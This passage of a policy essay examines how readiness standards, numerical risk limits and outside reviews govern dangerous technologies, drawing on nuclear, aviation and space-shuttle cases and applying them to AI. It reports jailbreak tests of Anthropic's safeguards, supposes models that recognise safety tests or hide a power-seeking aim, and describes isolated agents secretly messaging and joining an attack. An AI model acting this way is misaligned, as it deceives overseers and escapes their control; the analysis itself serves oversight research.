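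The most ambitious bill, AB 2647, would have let the state approve advanced designs that the federal government had licensed since 2005, according to Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026). Its sponsor replaced this exemption with a study shortly before the bill's first committee hearing. Newsroom America reported on 30 September 2026 that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed the nuclear assessment bill, so the 1976 condition still stands.

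Small reactors also produce high-level waste, so an exemption would drop the condition for them even though no one has met it. That could be good policy if the legislators of 1976 chose the wrong condition. The study may at least help people decide whether they still want the ban, a question the ban itself had discouraged the state from studying. Assemblymember Lisa Calderon, who wrote the bill, complained that in 2021 state agencies had left nuclear power out of their models of a carbon-free grid because of the ban.

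### How many accidental nuclear explosions are acceptable?

A numerical limit can apply to the danger itself, which avoids California's problem. Someone still has to choose the number and find out whether the technology meets it.

The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), a secret report written at Sandia Base in New Mexico, tried to do both for accidental nuclear explosions. It took its method from a 1955 Army study. For each major American disaster of the previous fifty years, the Army had worked out what size of nuclear explosion would have done as much damage. It reasoned that because the country had survived these disasters, it could survive accidental explosions at a similar rate. For peacetime, the Army proposed allowing only about a tenth of that rate.

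| Explosive yield of the weapon | Peacetime limit for the whole stockpile |
|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 accident in 100,000 years |
| 1–10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 years |
| 100–1,000 kilotons | 1 in 3,300 years |
| 10–100 kilotons | 1 in 500 years |
| 1–10 kilotons | 1 in 125 years |
| 0.1–1 kiloton | 1 in 20 years |

Together, these limits allow about one accidental nuclear explosion every 17 years, usually of one of the smallest weapons. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project thought the bottom row was too lax and recommended something stricter. It also called the figures debatable, partly because the public would blame the military for a nuclear explosion but might tolerate an earthquake.

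The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, suspects that the Army's work was sloppy. If accidents killed as many Americans on average as natural disasters do, about 500 a year by his estimate, the top row would imply 50 million deaths from a single explosion. But he seems to have missed that the peacetime limits were a tenth of the natural rate. That lowers the implied toll to about 5 million, which is high but conceivable for a bomb of that size on a large city.

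The report set a design goal for each weapon of less than 1 chance in 10 million of an accidental explosion over an assumed ten years in the stockpile. Nobody could check this by experience, because demonstrating it with 95% confidence would take 30 million weapons, each going ten years without such an accident. That is almost a thousand times as many as the US stockpile held at its peak.

Engineers therefore had to calculate the risk from its parts. They had test data, circuit diagrams and some intuition for component failures, but almost nothing for human error. The report used "educated guesses" that human error would cause about ten times as many accidents as faulty components, so the precise part of the calculation covered roughly a tenth of the estimated danger. Most military requirements of the time left human error out.

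If meeting the goal would make a weapon "militarily unusable", the limit for larger weapons that were ready for use rose 200-fold, to 1 in 50,000.

Four months later, the government told the public that the possibility of an accidental nuclear explosion was "so remote as to be negligible", according to the newspaper article *Report On Dangers Of Nuclear Weapon Mishap*. No such explosion is known to have happened. But after a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, a Sandia engineer concluded that one simple switch had prevented a hydrogen bomb from going off.

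Hellman applies the Army's method to a nuclear war that kills 100 million Americans. For such a war to kill no more people per year on average than natural disasters do, its chance must be below 1 in 200,000 a year. The years since Nagasaki show only that the chance is probably below 3.7% a year, a bound more than 7,000 times as high.

### Compton's limit

The best-known limit of this kind is attributed to Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Manhattan Project's work in Chicago. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him for a magazine, wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of a bomb setting fire to the atmosphere and ending the world had been more than about three in a million. She reported that the calculated chance was slightly less. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, which draws on a *Guardian* article,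 instead gives the chance as slightly less than one in three million, a ninth of the risk Buck described.

The evidence for either figure is poor. Buck's article appeared 14 years after the first test. In his 1956 memoir, Compton described a different standard, that the bomb must never be made unless the physicists could firmly conclude that it would not ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, later denied that there was ever any chance of this.

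Sources disagree about when the physicists did the work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes its then director, Jason Matheny, as saying that they did not do the calculations showing that ignition was impossible until after the first test. The best-known written analysis dates from 1946, but Bethe and others recalled working on the problem in 1942, so the physicists probably did check before the test. The three-in-a-million limit is better treated as a story that Compton may have told later than as a rule that anyone followed at the time.

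It is also hard to see how physicists could have calculated such a probability. The 1946 analysis compared how much energy burning nitrogen would release with how fast the hot gas would lose it. Such a comparison gives a margin of safety. To get a probability, someone must also estimate the chance that the physicists made a mistake, which can't be calculated from an equation.

This chance can easily be the largest part of the risk. Suppose a calculation gives a risk of three in a million, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, in which case the risk is 1%. The total is then 13 in a million, more than four times the supposed limit. Experts do make such errors. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that most of the lithium in the bomb would not contribute usefully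 to the reaction.

### A Compton constant for AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, wants companies building superintelligence to calculate the probability that they will lose control of it. He calls this probability the Compton constant. PC Gamer reports that he and three of his students put it at 90%. He hopes that if several companies calculated it by an agreed method, the results would create political pressure for safety rules.

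The estimate comes from a 2025 paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. Tegmark and his students had weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones in four games. In one, the weaker model had to find a flaw the stronger one had hidden in a computer program. They used the results to calculate how well a chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one, would control a system 400 rating points ahead of the first supervisor. In chess, a player with that advantage would score about 10 points in 11 games. The calculated success rate ranged from 9% to 52%, depending on the game.

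These are real measurements of the games, but turning them into a probability of catastrophe requires assuming that the games resemble supervising a superintelligence, that the gap will be about that large, that developers will rely on this method alone, and that each failure means permanent loss of control. Someone who doubts any of these assumptions could defend a very different probability.

Even so, 90% is 300,000 times Compton's reported limit. If the estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 300 times the limit. A crude estimate can therefore be good enough to refuse permission but not to grant it, since an estimate as low as two in a million would require almost complete confidence in every assumption. Until researchers understood AI far better than they do now, a numerical limit for loss of control would work much like a ban.

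### Technical conditions for resuming AI development

Finke discusses three kinds of technical progress that might let countries relax a treaty limiting AI, but does not recommend any of them or consider any sufficient by itself.

The most demanding test is a mathematical proof of safety. Under a plan Tegmark and Steve Omohundro published in 2023, researchers would extract the algorithms a neural network has learned, write the safety requirements in a form a computer can check, and prove that the algorithms satisfy them. Unlike testing, a proof would cover inputs nobody has tried, but it would cover only the requirements as written. Nobody knows how to state that a system must not help anyone start a war as precisely as programmers can state that software must not write to a certain file. Finke observes that many AI developers consider provably safe AI intractable.

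A second condition would require a capable system to withstand paid attackers. Finke's example is a set of safeguards that Anthropic tested in 2025. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get forbidden answers to ten questions about dangerous subjects. Many got some answers, but none found a method that worked on all ten. When Anthropic then opened a challenge to the public, several people got past every question within five days.

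The first result was weaker than it sounds. If complete breaks come at random, 3,000 hours without one shows only that they probably happen less than once per 1,000 hours of attack. If people use a popular system for a million hours a day and spend one hour in a thousand attacking it, they will put in 3,000 hours of attack every three days. Safeguards seem to be improving, though. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had broken every system they tried, but some newer ones took hours instead of minutes.

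Miotti suggests measuring a model's resistance to attack in money, for instance by requiring that breaking its safeguards cost more than $100,000. The test is clear, but if the method spreads online, only the first attacker has to pay. Resistance to attackers also doesn't show that a system has no harmful aims of its own.

The third condition addresses that danger. Researchers would break a model's computation into "features", distinct concepts that people can understand, until together they explained everything the model produced. Most researchers who study the insides of AI models take this approach, according to Finke, but they have no agreed definition of success that a treaty could use. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic wrote that their best method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

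An explanation of 99.9% of a model's behaviour might still omit the part that matters, because a plan to seize power could stay inactive until a rare opportunity arose. People might also understand each feature without understanding what millions of them do together. If researchers did find a harmful aim, they would still need a way to remove it.

### Working to the letter

A company with billions of dollars at stake will try hard to satisfy a list of conditions whether or not this makes its product safer. Volkswagen cheated to satisfy a US law that limited the nitrogen oxides a car could emit in a standard laboratory test. It fitted its diesel cars with software that detected the test and turned up the pollution controls. In 2015 US regulators announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a sufficiently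 capable AI system might learn to recognise a safety test without anyone intending it.

Companies can also defeat the purpose of a test without breaking any rule. A developer who knows the ten forbidden questions can train a model to refuse those ten. A model that refuses nearly everything will also pass, and the safeguards in Anthropic's first test turned away many harmless requests. Governments can defeat the purpose of a condition too. Finke mentions a possible requirement that each country submit a report on how it will handle advanced AI. A country could meet that requirement by submitting a plan it never intends to follow.

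Examiners can prevent some of this by publishing the property they require and keeping the test questions secret. They can also require that the system remain useful, and check it in ordinary use as well as in the laboratory. Researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars' exhaust on real roads.

### What the list leaves out

A list can also omit a danger that nobody foresaw. Miotti notes that people regularly discover what an AI model can do long after millions have started using it.

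A list can leave out a danger that its writers know about. The limits recommended in 1957 covered only nuclear explosions. In February 1958, the government admitted that an accident could spread poisonous dust if a weapon's conventional explosives went off. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, this happened in the 1960s when American bombers crashed in Spain and Greenland, scattering plutonium. The crashes did not count against the limits because they did not cause a nuclear explosion.

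A list may also omit reasons to stop waiting. California's legislators wrote their conditions for new reactors before climate change was a political issue, so the conditions do not include the carbon emissions that those reactors might prevent.

These are good reasons to let a judge consider things not on the list. Supporters of lists can answer that a vague standard is easier to bend, and both older cases support them. In the 1957 report, the limit that rose 200-fold was the one with the loosest wording, "militarily unusable". In California, no official could quietly declare the waste problem close enough to solved. Anyone who wanted new reactors had to introduce a bill and defend it in public, where opponents could try to stop it. But a precise list is equally hard to change when it is wrong.

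One compromise is to treat the list as a minimum. A developer must meet every condition, and reviewers may still refuse permission because of a danger the list omits. This protects against gaps in the list and makes it hard for a friendly reviewer to waive a known problem, but it brings back the uncertainty of a holistic test.

Finke proposes instead to restrict AI first and write the list later. A new international organisation would spend five years drafting conditions, which the member countries would then have to accept. The precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries mainly to research. They agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. The delay would let the drafters use what they had learned. But if the countries cannot agree on conditions after five years, the treaty ends unless they extend it for two more. A country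 that wanted the restrictions gone could reject every list and then refuse the extension.

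## Holistic tests by external reviewers

A panel of outside reviewers often judges a holistic test. Whether their judgement protects anyone depends on the question they are asked, the evidence they see and whether anyone must act on their findings.

### From the question to the decision

Whoever commissions a review decides what it covers. Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed the nuclear power station that Belarus was building near the Lithuanian border. The Lithuania Tribune's *IAEA didn't look into Lithuanian concerns over Belarusian N-plant* quotes the head of Lithuania's nuclear inspectorate, who complained that the experts had completed only one or two of six possible modules. They examined whether the design could withstand external threats, but not Lithuania's main concerns, which were how Belarus had chosen the site and how the plant would affect the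 environment. Lithuania opposed the plant, so it had a reason to stress the gaps. But Belarus could truthfully say that international experts had reviewed the plant's safety, and few people would ask which parts they had covered.

The applicant usually assembles the evidence, because nobody else has most of it. The evidence therefore reflects how the builders understand the technology, and probably omits whatever they overlooked. Reviewers can partly correct for this by asking for raw records, interviewing junior engineers without their managers present, or running their own tests.

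Choosing the reviewers involves a compromise between expertise and independence. The people who know a technology best have usually worked for the companies that make it and may hope to do so again, while people with no ties to the industry may struggle to follow the evidence. An applicant who picks the panel can also choose experts already known to hold favourable views, without bribing or misleading anyone.

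Reviewers also need access. In *Irresponsible attitude of Belarus towards nuclear safety*, published by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Lithuanian foreign minister accuses Belarus of making a long-planned visit by European nuclear regulators impossible. In an ordinary review, a refused visit may just mean that no report appears. Under a readiness standard, it should count against the applicant, who has the burden of proof.

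The panel then has to combine its members' opinions into one verdict. Suppose nine of ten reviewers put the chance of disaster at 1% and the tenth puts it at 50%. The average is 5.9%, but a panel that works by consensus will probably describe the risk as low, without telling readers that one reviewer was alarmed or why. A panel can avoid this by publishing each member's estimate and any dissenting opinion. Dissents can matter long afterwards, as Judge Weeramantry's has in debates over the burden of proof.

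Finally, somebody has to act on the reviewers' verdict. In November 2020, the FDA asked eleven outside advisers whether the one favourable trial of aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug seven months later, and three of the advisers resigned after the decision. The agency reasoned that the drug cleared protein plaques from the brain and that this was likely to help patients, but it had not asked the committee about approval on that basis.

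The FDA's advisers could only advise, whereas the FDA could have kept the drug off the market. Companies and governments show more to an adviser who can't stop them, and an adviser can be franker about doubts because their opinion isn't final. A reviewer with a veto becomes a target for lobbying and may refuse too much to avoid blame, which is Viscusi and Zeckhauser's complaint about the FDA. But a readiness standard needs someone who can say no, so advice can support a standard only if the law makes a decision-maker wait for the advice and gives that person the power to refuse.

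### Is a country ready for nuclear power?

The closest existing test of a whole society's readiness is the IAEA's scheme for countries that want nuclear power. The IAEA's *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* divides the preparations into three phases, which together usually take 10 to 15 years.

| Phase | What the country does | What it should be ready for at the end |
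|---|---|---|
| 1 | Considers whether to have nuclear power | Making an informed commitment |
| 2 | Prepares for contracts and construction | Inviting bids or negotiating a contract |
| 3 | Builds the first power station | Operating it |

In each phase, the country works on the same 19 issues, few of which are about reactors. They include nuclear law, the regulator, financing, the electricity grid, trained staff, emergency planning, security, radioactive waste and public involvement. California made waste an absolute condition for new reactors, but the IAEA's reviewers treat it as one of the 19 issues. The conditions within each issue can be quite demanding. For example, a country in the first phase has to recognise that a severe accident will always be possible and that it would need to deal with the consequences.

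The scheme's one large gap is that it assumes the country is politically, economically and socially stable. Each power station is a commitment of about 100 years, but reviewers do not ask governments to promise stability for that long, and few governments could.

Since 2009 the IAEA has sent review missions to countries that request them. Its *Guidelines for Preparing and Conducting an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)* (2017) sets out the procedure. The government first evaluates itself on all 19 issues, eight to twelve months before the main visit. The people developing the programme write this evaluation. The agency checks that they have documents to support their statements, then sends two officials to agree the terms of the review.

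The team usually has eight to eleven members, and the agency expects each to have at least 15 years' experience. It excludes citizens of the host country and anyone with a conflict of interest. The agency proposes the members and makes the final choice in consultation with the host. The visit lasts seven working days in the first phase and eleven in the second, and consists mostly of interviews. The reviewers send their slides to the host at least a day before each interview, which gives officials time to find the right document but also to prepare an answer.

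For each condition, the team decides by consensus whether the country still needs to take significant action, minor action or none. Local experts comment on the drafts during the visit. Once both sides have agreed on a preliminary report, the government may correct factual errors but can't change the recommendations. The IAEA publishes the final report unless the government objects in writing within three months. The model report has no section for dissent.

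The missions do not certify that a country is ready. According to the guidelines, a mission is not an audit, does not endorse the government's self-evaluation and does not confirm that its measures work. Nobody may treat the results as a "release stamp". For example, reviewers can establish that a country looked for possible sites and set criteria, but a separate specialist review judges whether the criteria were any good. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Saudi Arabia's nuclear infrastructure* points out that the government also decides whether to follow the recommendations.

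The agency is also not neutral about nuclear power. Its main objective under its statute is "to accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. Its staff are therefore unlikely to tell a country that it should never build a reactor, even when that is true. They may still be excellent judges of a country's preparations, and they have good reason to fear another accident.

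### Uzbekistan's two reviews

In 2017 Uzbekistan agreed with Russia to build two large reactors by 2030, according to the IAEA. Two years later, its energy ministry asked for a second-phase review mission, which examines whether a country is ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract. The mission took place from 24 May to 3 June 2021 (IAEA, 2021), four years after Uzbekistan had picked its supplier.

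The reviewers praised the government's support for the programme and its significant progress, and recommended further work. Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan is ready to build its first nuclear power plant* (2021) reported that inspectors had found everything to be going to plan and in compliance with all regulatory requirements, but such a mission doesn't check compliance.

The IAEA recommends a follow-up visit after 18 to 30 months. Uzbekistan's came after five years, in June 2026. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights Uzbekistan's nuclear infrastructure progress* reports that builders had poured the concrete for the first reactor a month earlier. The plan had also changed to two small reactors and two large ones, none of which was the model in the 2017 agreement. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the government had worked on the earlier recommendations but still had to strengthen its regulator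 and finish its feasibility studies. The 2017 guidelines limit a follow-up team to checking progress on old recommendations, so the team could not make new ones about the change of reactors.

The reviews could not make Uzbekistan's government finish its preparations before it started building, though they may well have improved those preparations. Uzbekistan broke no rule of the scheme, and none of this shows that the plant will be unsafe.

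A deputy minister in Vietnam read even more into a review. On the second day of an 11-day IAEA mission in December 2025, Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam undergoes IAEA nuclear infrastructure assessment* (2025) reported him as saying that completing the assessment corresponded to the second milestone and signalled that Vietnam was ready to prepare bidding documents. On this reading, a country becomes ready by completing a review, whatever the reviewers find. The IAEA makes this mistake easier when it tells the public, as it did in an article about Poland, that its missions "assess a country's readiness".

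The United Arab Emirates took advice from external reviewers but left the licensing decision to its own nuclear regulator, which could refuse. In 2018 it hosted the first IAEA mission to examine whether a country was ready to operate a nuclear power station. World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes UAE nuclear infrastructure review* quotes the team leader, who found the country well focused but added that "some work remains to be done". The regulator did not grant a licence for the first reactor until February 2020. A government could turn this arrangement into a readiness standard by barring its regulator from issuing a licence until the country had completed the actions the reviewers judged significant.

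### The Nimrod safety case

Reviewers can judge an argument more easily if the applicant lays it out in full. In a safety case, the applicant starts with an overall claim, such as that an aircraft is acceptably safe for certain missions, then breaks it into smaller claims (leaking fuel cannot reach a hot pipe, the crew could put out a fire) and attaches evidence to each. A reviewer can then look for the weakest step in the argument. Britain extended safety cases to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people.

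Sujan (2016) describes safety cases as an accepted way for companies in industries such as petrochemicals to show that they have been disciplined in managing risks. It also cites studies that found a lack of evidence about how well safety cases work as a regulatory tool. Critics say that companies treat them as a box-ticking exercise, and their main example is an aircraft that had a safety case.

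On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry that reported in 2009. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that the work took almost four years and cost over £400,000. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In a later speech, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he recalled a large amount of paperwork in which the aircraft was described as safe when it clearly was not.

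Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's explanation that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave also criticised QinetiQ for endorsing work it had not properly checked. An independent adviser adds little scrutiny if they share everyone else's assumption that the aircraft is safe.

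Safety cases make this mistake easier because their writers start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", but the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) lists this as one of only four of his 84 recommendations that the government rejected. A new name alone would probably have achieved little. Regulators could do more by paying a second team to argue that the system is unsafe, giving it the same access to the evidence and rewarding it for finding a flaw.

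The inquiry did not condemn safety cases as a method. Haddon-Cave concluded that people working with proper skill and care would have found the fire risk, and that the aircraft would not have been lost. That is a good reason to do safety cases well. But outsiders often see only a safety case's length, cost and list of contributors, and they can't easily tell from these whether it was done carefully.

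### Flight readiness reviews

In NASA's reviews before space shuttle launches, managers could stop a flight, while the IAEA's missions have no comparable power. Contractors first certified their own parts. Managers at successively higher levels then reviewed the open problems, until a senior official decided whether to launch. Most of those involved worked for NASA or its contractors, so this was not external review. The system failed twice, both times over a problem that its reviewers already knew about.

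On several early flights, hot gas damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. In 1985 NASA formally restricted launches because of the problem, then waived the restriction for flight after flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* disaster, observed that the criteria in readiness reviews gradually became less strict. Each time a shuttle returned safely despite a known flaw, people took this as evidence that they could accept the flaw again.

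On the evening before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned that the cold might stop the O-rings in the booster joints from sealing. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected strongly, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers met privately and withdrew the advice over their engineers' objections. The senior officials who gave the final approval did not know about the argument. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

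Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, later testified that his side had ended up trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and could not. A readiness review is supposed to put the burden of proof on those who want to launch. Nobody had changed that rule, but NASA was under pressure to fly more often. It had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and aimed for 24 a year by 1990.

*Columbia* was lost in a similar way. In October 2002, insulating foam broke off another shuttle's fuel tank and struck one of its boosters. At the readiness review for the next flight, managers accepted the argument that foam had never caused a disaster. They asked engineers to find out why the foam had come off, but the deadline was moved to after *Columbia*'s launch in January 2003. During that launch, foam from the same part of the tank broke a hole in the wing. While *Columbia* was in orbit, the manager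 who chaired the mission's management team wrote in an email that the earlier reasons for flying were "lousy". The shuttle disintegrated as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

After 112 flights without a disaster caused by foam, the formula for clean records showed only that the chance of one was probably below 2.7% per flight. Managers treated the record as much stronger evidence of safety than that. They were also trying to finish a stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and some had received a screen saver that counted down to that date.

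The investigation board recommended a technical authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs. A reviewer who has to meet a launch date will find it hard to refuse approval and easy to believe that the evidence is good enough. But independence would not have been sufficient if the dissenting engineers still had no way to reach the person who made the decision.

### What a passed test is worth

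Even honest reviewers with full access may learn less from a series of tests than they expect. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a simple model of this, in which a system with a catastrophe risk of *r* fails each test with probability *r*. A system with a 10% risk therefore has a 90% chance of passing each one.

Suppose reviewers think a system's risk is equally likely to be 10% or some higher figure. If the risk stays the same between tests and the results are independent, the reviewers can use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the true risk is 10%.

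| Possible risks | After one pass | After three passes | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 80% | 82% | 99% | 11% |
| 10% or 20% | 53% | 59% | 33% |

A system with a 10% risk passes three tests in a row 73% of the time. A system with an 80% risk does so less than 1% of the time, so three passes nearly rule out a risk that high. But a system with a 20% risk passes all three 51% of the time, so the reviewers can be only 59% confident that the risk is 10% rather than 20%. To be 95% confident, they would need 25 passes in a row, and even a system with a 10% risk has only a 7% chance of passing that many.

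Bostrom concludes that such tests are better at separating "clearly terrible" from "not obviously terrible" systems than at measuring moderate risks. In his full model, safety work also cuts the risk by a fifth between tests, which makes repeated passes slightly weaker evidence about the initial risk. He still finds that testing improves the outcome.

High confidence is also easy to misread. After three passes in the top row, reviewers can be 99% confident that the risk is 10%, so their best estimate of it is about 11%. The headline "Reviewers 99% confident in test result" would suggest a much lower risk.

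The table assumes that each test gives new information. If the three tests are so similar that any system that passes one will pass them all, three passes count as one, and confidence in the top row falls from 99% to 82%. If a system can recognise tests and behaves well in all of them, its passes give no information about its risk, and the reviewers should stay at even odds however many tests it passes.

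The same problem affects panels of people. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 reviews. But if there is also a 10% chance that the flaw lies in an assumption they all share and wouldn't question, the panel will miss it at least one time in ten, even with fifty more reviewers who share that assumption.

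Reviewers share assumptions because they trained in the same departments, read the same papers or rely on the same file from the applicant. Knight and Leveson's programmers made some of the same mistakes even though they worked separately. One reviewer from a different discipline, with separate evidence, may therefore be more useful than several additional specialists. The specialists will often be able to answer the outsider's objections easily, but hearing them all is worthwhile if one exposes a blind spot the specialists share.

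### Outside review of AI developers

AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether their systems are ready. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could make up much of the shortfall without solving open scientific problems.

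Several of the gaps matter especially to a reviewer. Most policies don't make clear who has the final decision on a step such as pausing development, or who can veto it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, so an outsider often has no standard for judging the result. Most also scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and looking for these is the main thing a holistic test can add to a list. The scores involve subjective judgement and measure written promises, so a company may do more or less in practice than its policy requires.

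The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave outsiders an unusually close look at OpenAI's systems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published its findings in August 2026, about six weeks after the attack. It reported that some 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined in the attack. Counting these requires detailed records of what the agents did, so METR evidently had far more to work with than a reviewer who can only query a finished model. But METR was investigating an accident, not deciding whether to permit a test, and OpenAI had already chosen to pause some of its training.

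In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Embedded evaluators can see experiments while they are running and talk to the people who are worried about them. At NASA, such evaluators might have brought the Thiokol engineers' warning to someone outside the chain of command. The companies promised access but not a veto, and it is too early to judge the pledges by results. Evaluators will find it hard to challenge a company when it matters most if the company can choose them, end their contracts and decide what they may publish.

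An audit duty like the one in Illinois requires a company to be reviewed, but leaves open what standard the auditors should compare it with. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the safety policy it has published, but the SaferAI researchers note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Many of these policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". An auditor could honestly report that a company had kept such a promise whatever it had done.

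When reviewers see a safety case matters as much as what they can access. OpenAI published a paper in September 2026 about safety cases made before training. A reviewer who sees the argument at that stage can object before a dangerous system exists, whereas a capability trigger takes effect only after a model has crossed the threshold. But the reviewer has to rely on predictions about a system nobody has been able to test. Developers could use one safety case to get permission to train a model and require another, with measurements, before anyone uses it.

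All of these arrangements depend on somebody understanding the evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that this is becoming harder to take for granted. In the past, a good safety case was evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. If AI writes the safety case and managers are in a hurry to approve it, the argument may be coherent even though no human has thought it through. This could repeat the Nimrod problem with documents that are better written and take much less work to produce.

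The proposed remedy is to assess the decision-maker as well as the system. The person responsible would have to make a written case that they understood four things: the system in its setting, the argument that it is safe, the decision, and how people had framed it. They would have to show that they could explain each one, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they did not understand and say whether it mattered. An examiner might change one fact in the safety case and ask which conclusions no longer held.

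The method also includes a search for "felicitous falsehoods", which are simplifications that are untrue but close enough for the decision at hand. For example, assuming a constant accident rate is close enough for similar engines but not for buried mine waste.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its software, and on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about superintelligence. They found that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the system's design as well as the argument for its safety. However, this was an exercise in which they worked through assigned roles, using a method they had developed themselves. They also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken one yet.

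## Scientific consensus and public consent as conditions

Officials who fully understand a technology can still lack the authority to impose its risks on other people. Some proposals for readiness standards therefore require public consent as well as scientific agreement. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". More than 800 experts and public figures had signed when the institute released it on 22 October 2025, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). More than 71,000 people have now signed.

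### What the Statement leaves open

The signatories do not specify which scientists must agree. In a 2023 survey of thousands of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the question's wording. In a smaller survey of AI experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. A poll of all AI researchers would therefore include many who don't know the main arguments for concern, while a poll of safety specialists would consist mostly of people who chose the field because they were already concerned.

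It is also unclear what the scientists have to agree on. The words "will be done" require a prediction about what developers will do. A researcher might believe that somebody has found a safe method and still expect a company in a hurry to ignore it.

Signatories also disagree about what counts as safe. Hardin's (2026) press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when someone misuses them. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe. He signed because he wants the risk to be very low, though not zero.

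Even the definition of superintelligence varies. The Statement's page defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release defines it as AI that can outperform them at "most". A system that beat everyone at mathematics and programming but couldn't run a company might meet the press release's definition but not the Statement's.

The Statement also does not specify how much agreement is enough, who measures it, or how long it has to last. Suppose a government would lift the prohibition if a poll of 2,000 people showed at least 60% support, and true support stayed at 58%. A single poll would have a 3.5% chance of reaching 60%, but with monthly polls for two years, the chance that at least one would reach it rises to 57%. Requiring three such results in a row would almost eliminate the risk of lifting the prohibition by chance.

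Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks any workable version of the policy would be much less appealing to sign, because enforcing it would take a global body with enormous power. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a good defence of a petition, but the legislators who banned child labour had to specify ages and hours, and anyone who turned the Statement into law would have to define "broad" and "strong".

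### Evidence and permission

Scientific consensus is evidence about how large a risk is, while public consent is permission to impose it. Either condition can be met without the other. A surgeon who correctly judges an operation to be safe still needs the patient's permission, and a patient may agree to an operation that most surgeons consider reckless.

A technology can have scientific consensus without public consent, or public consent without scientific consensus. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most Americans would want a human involved in reading their medical scans even if an AI tool had proved more accurate. In contrast, Oregon's voters legalised supervised use of the hallucinogen psilocybin in 2020, with 56% in favour, although the American Psychiatric Association opposed the measure and federal regulators had not approved the drug as safe and effective.

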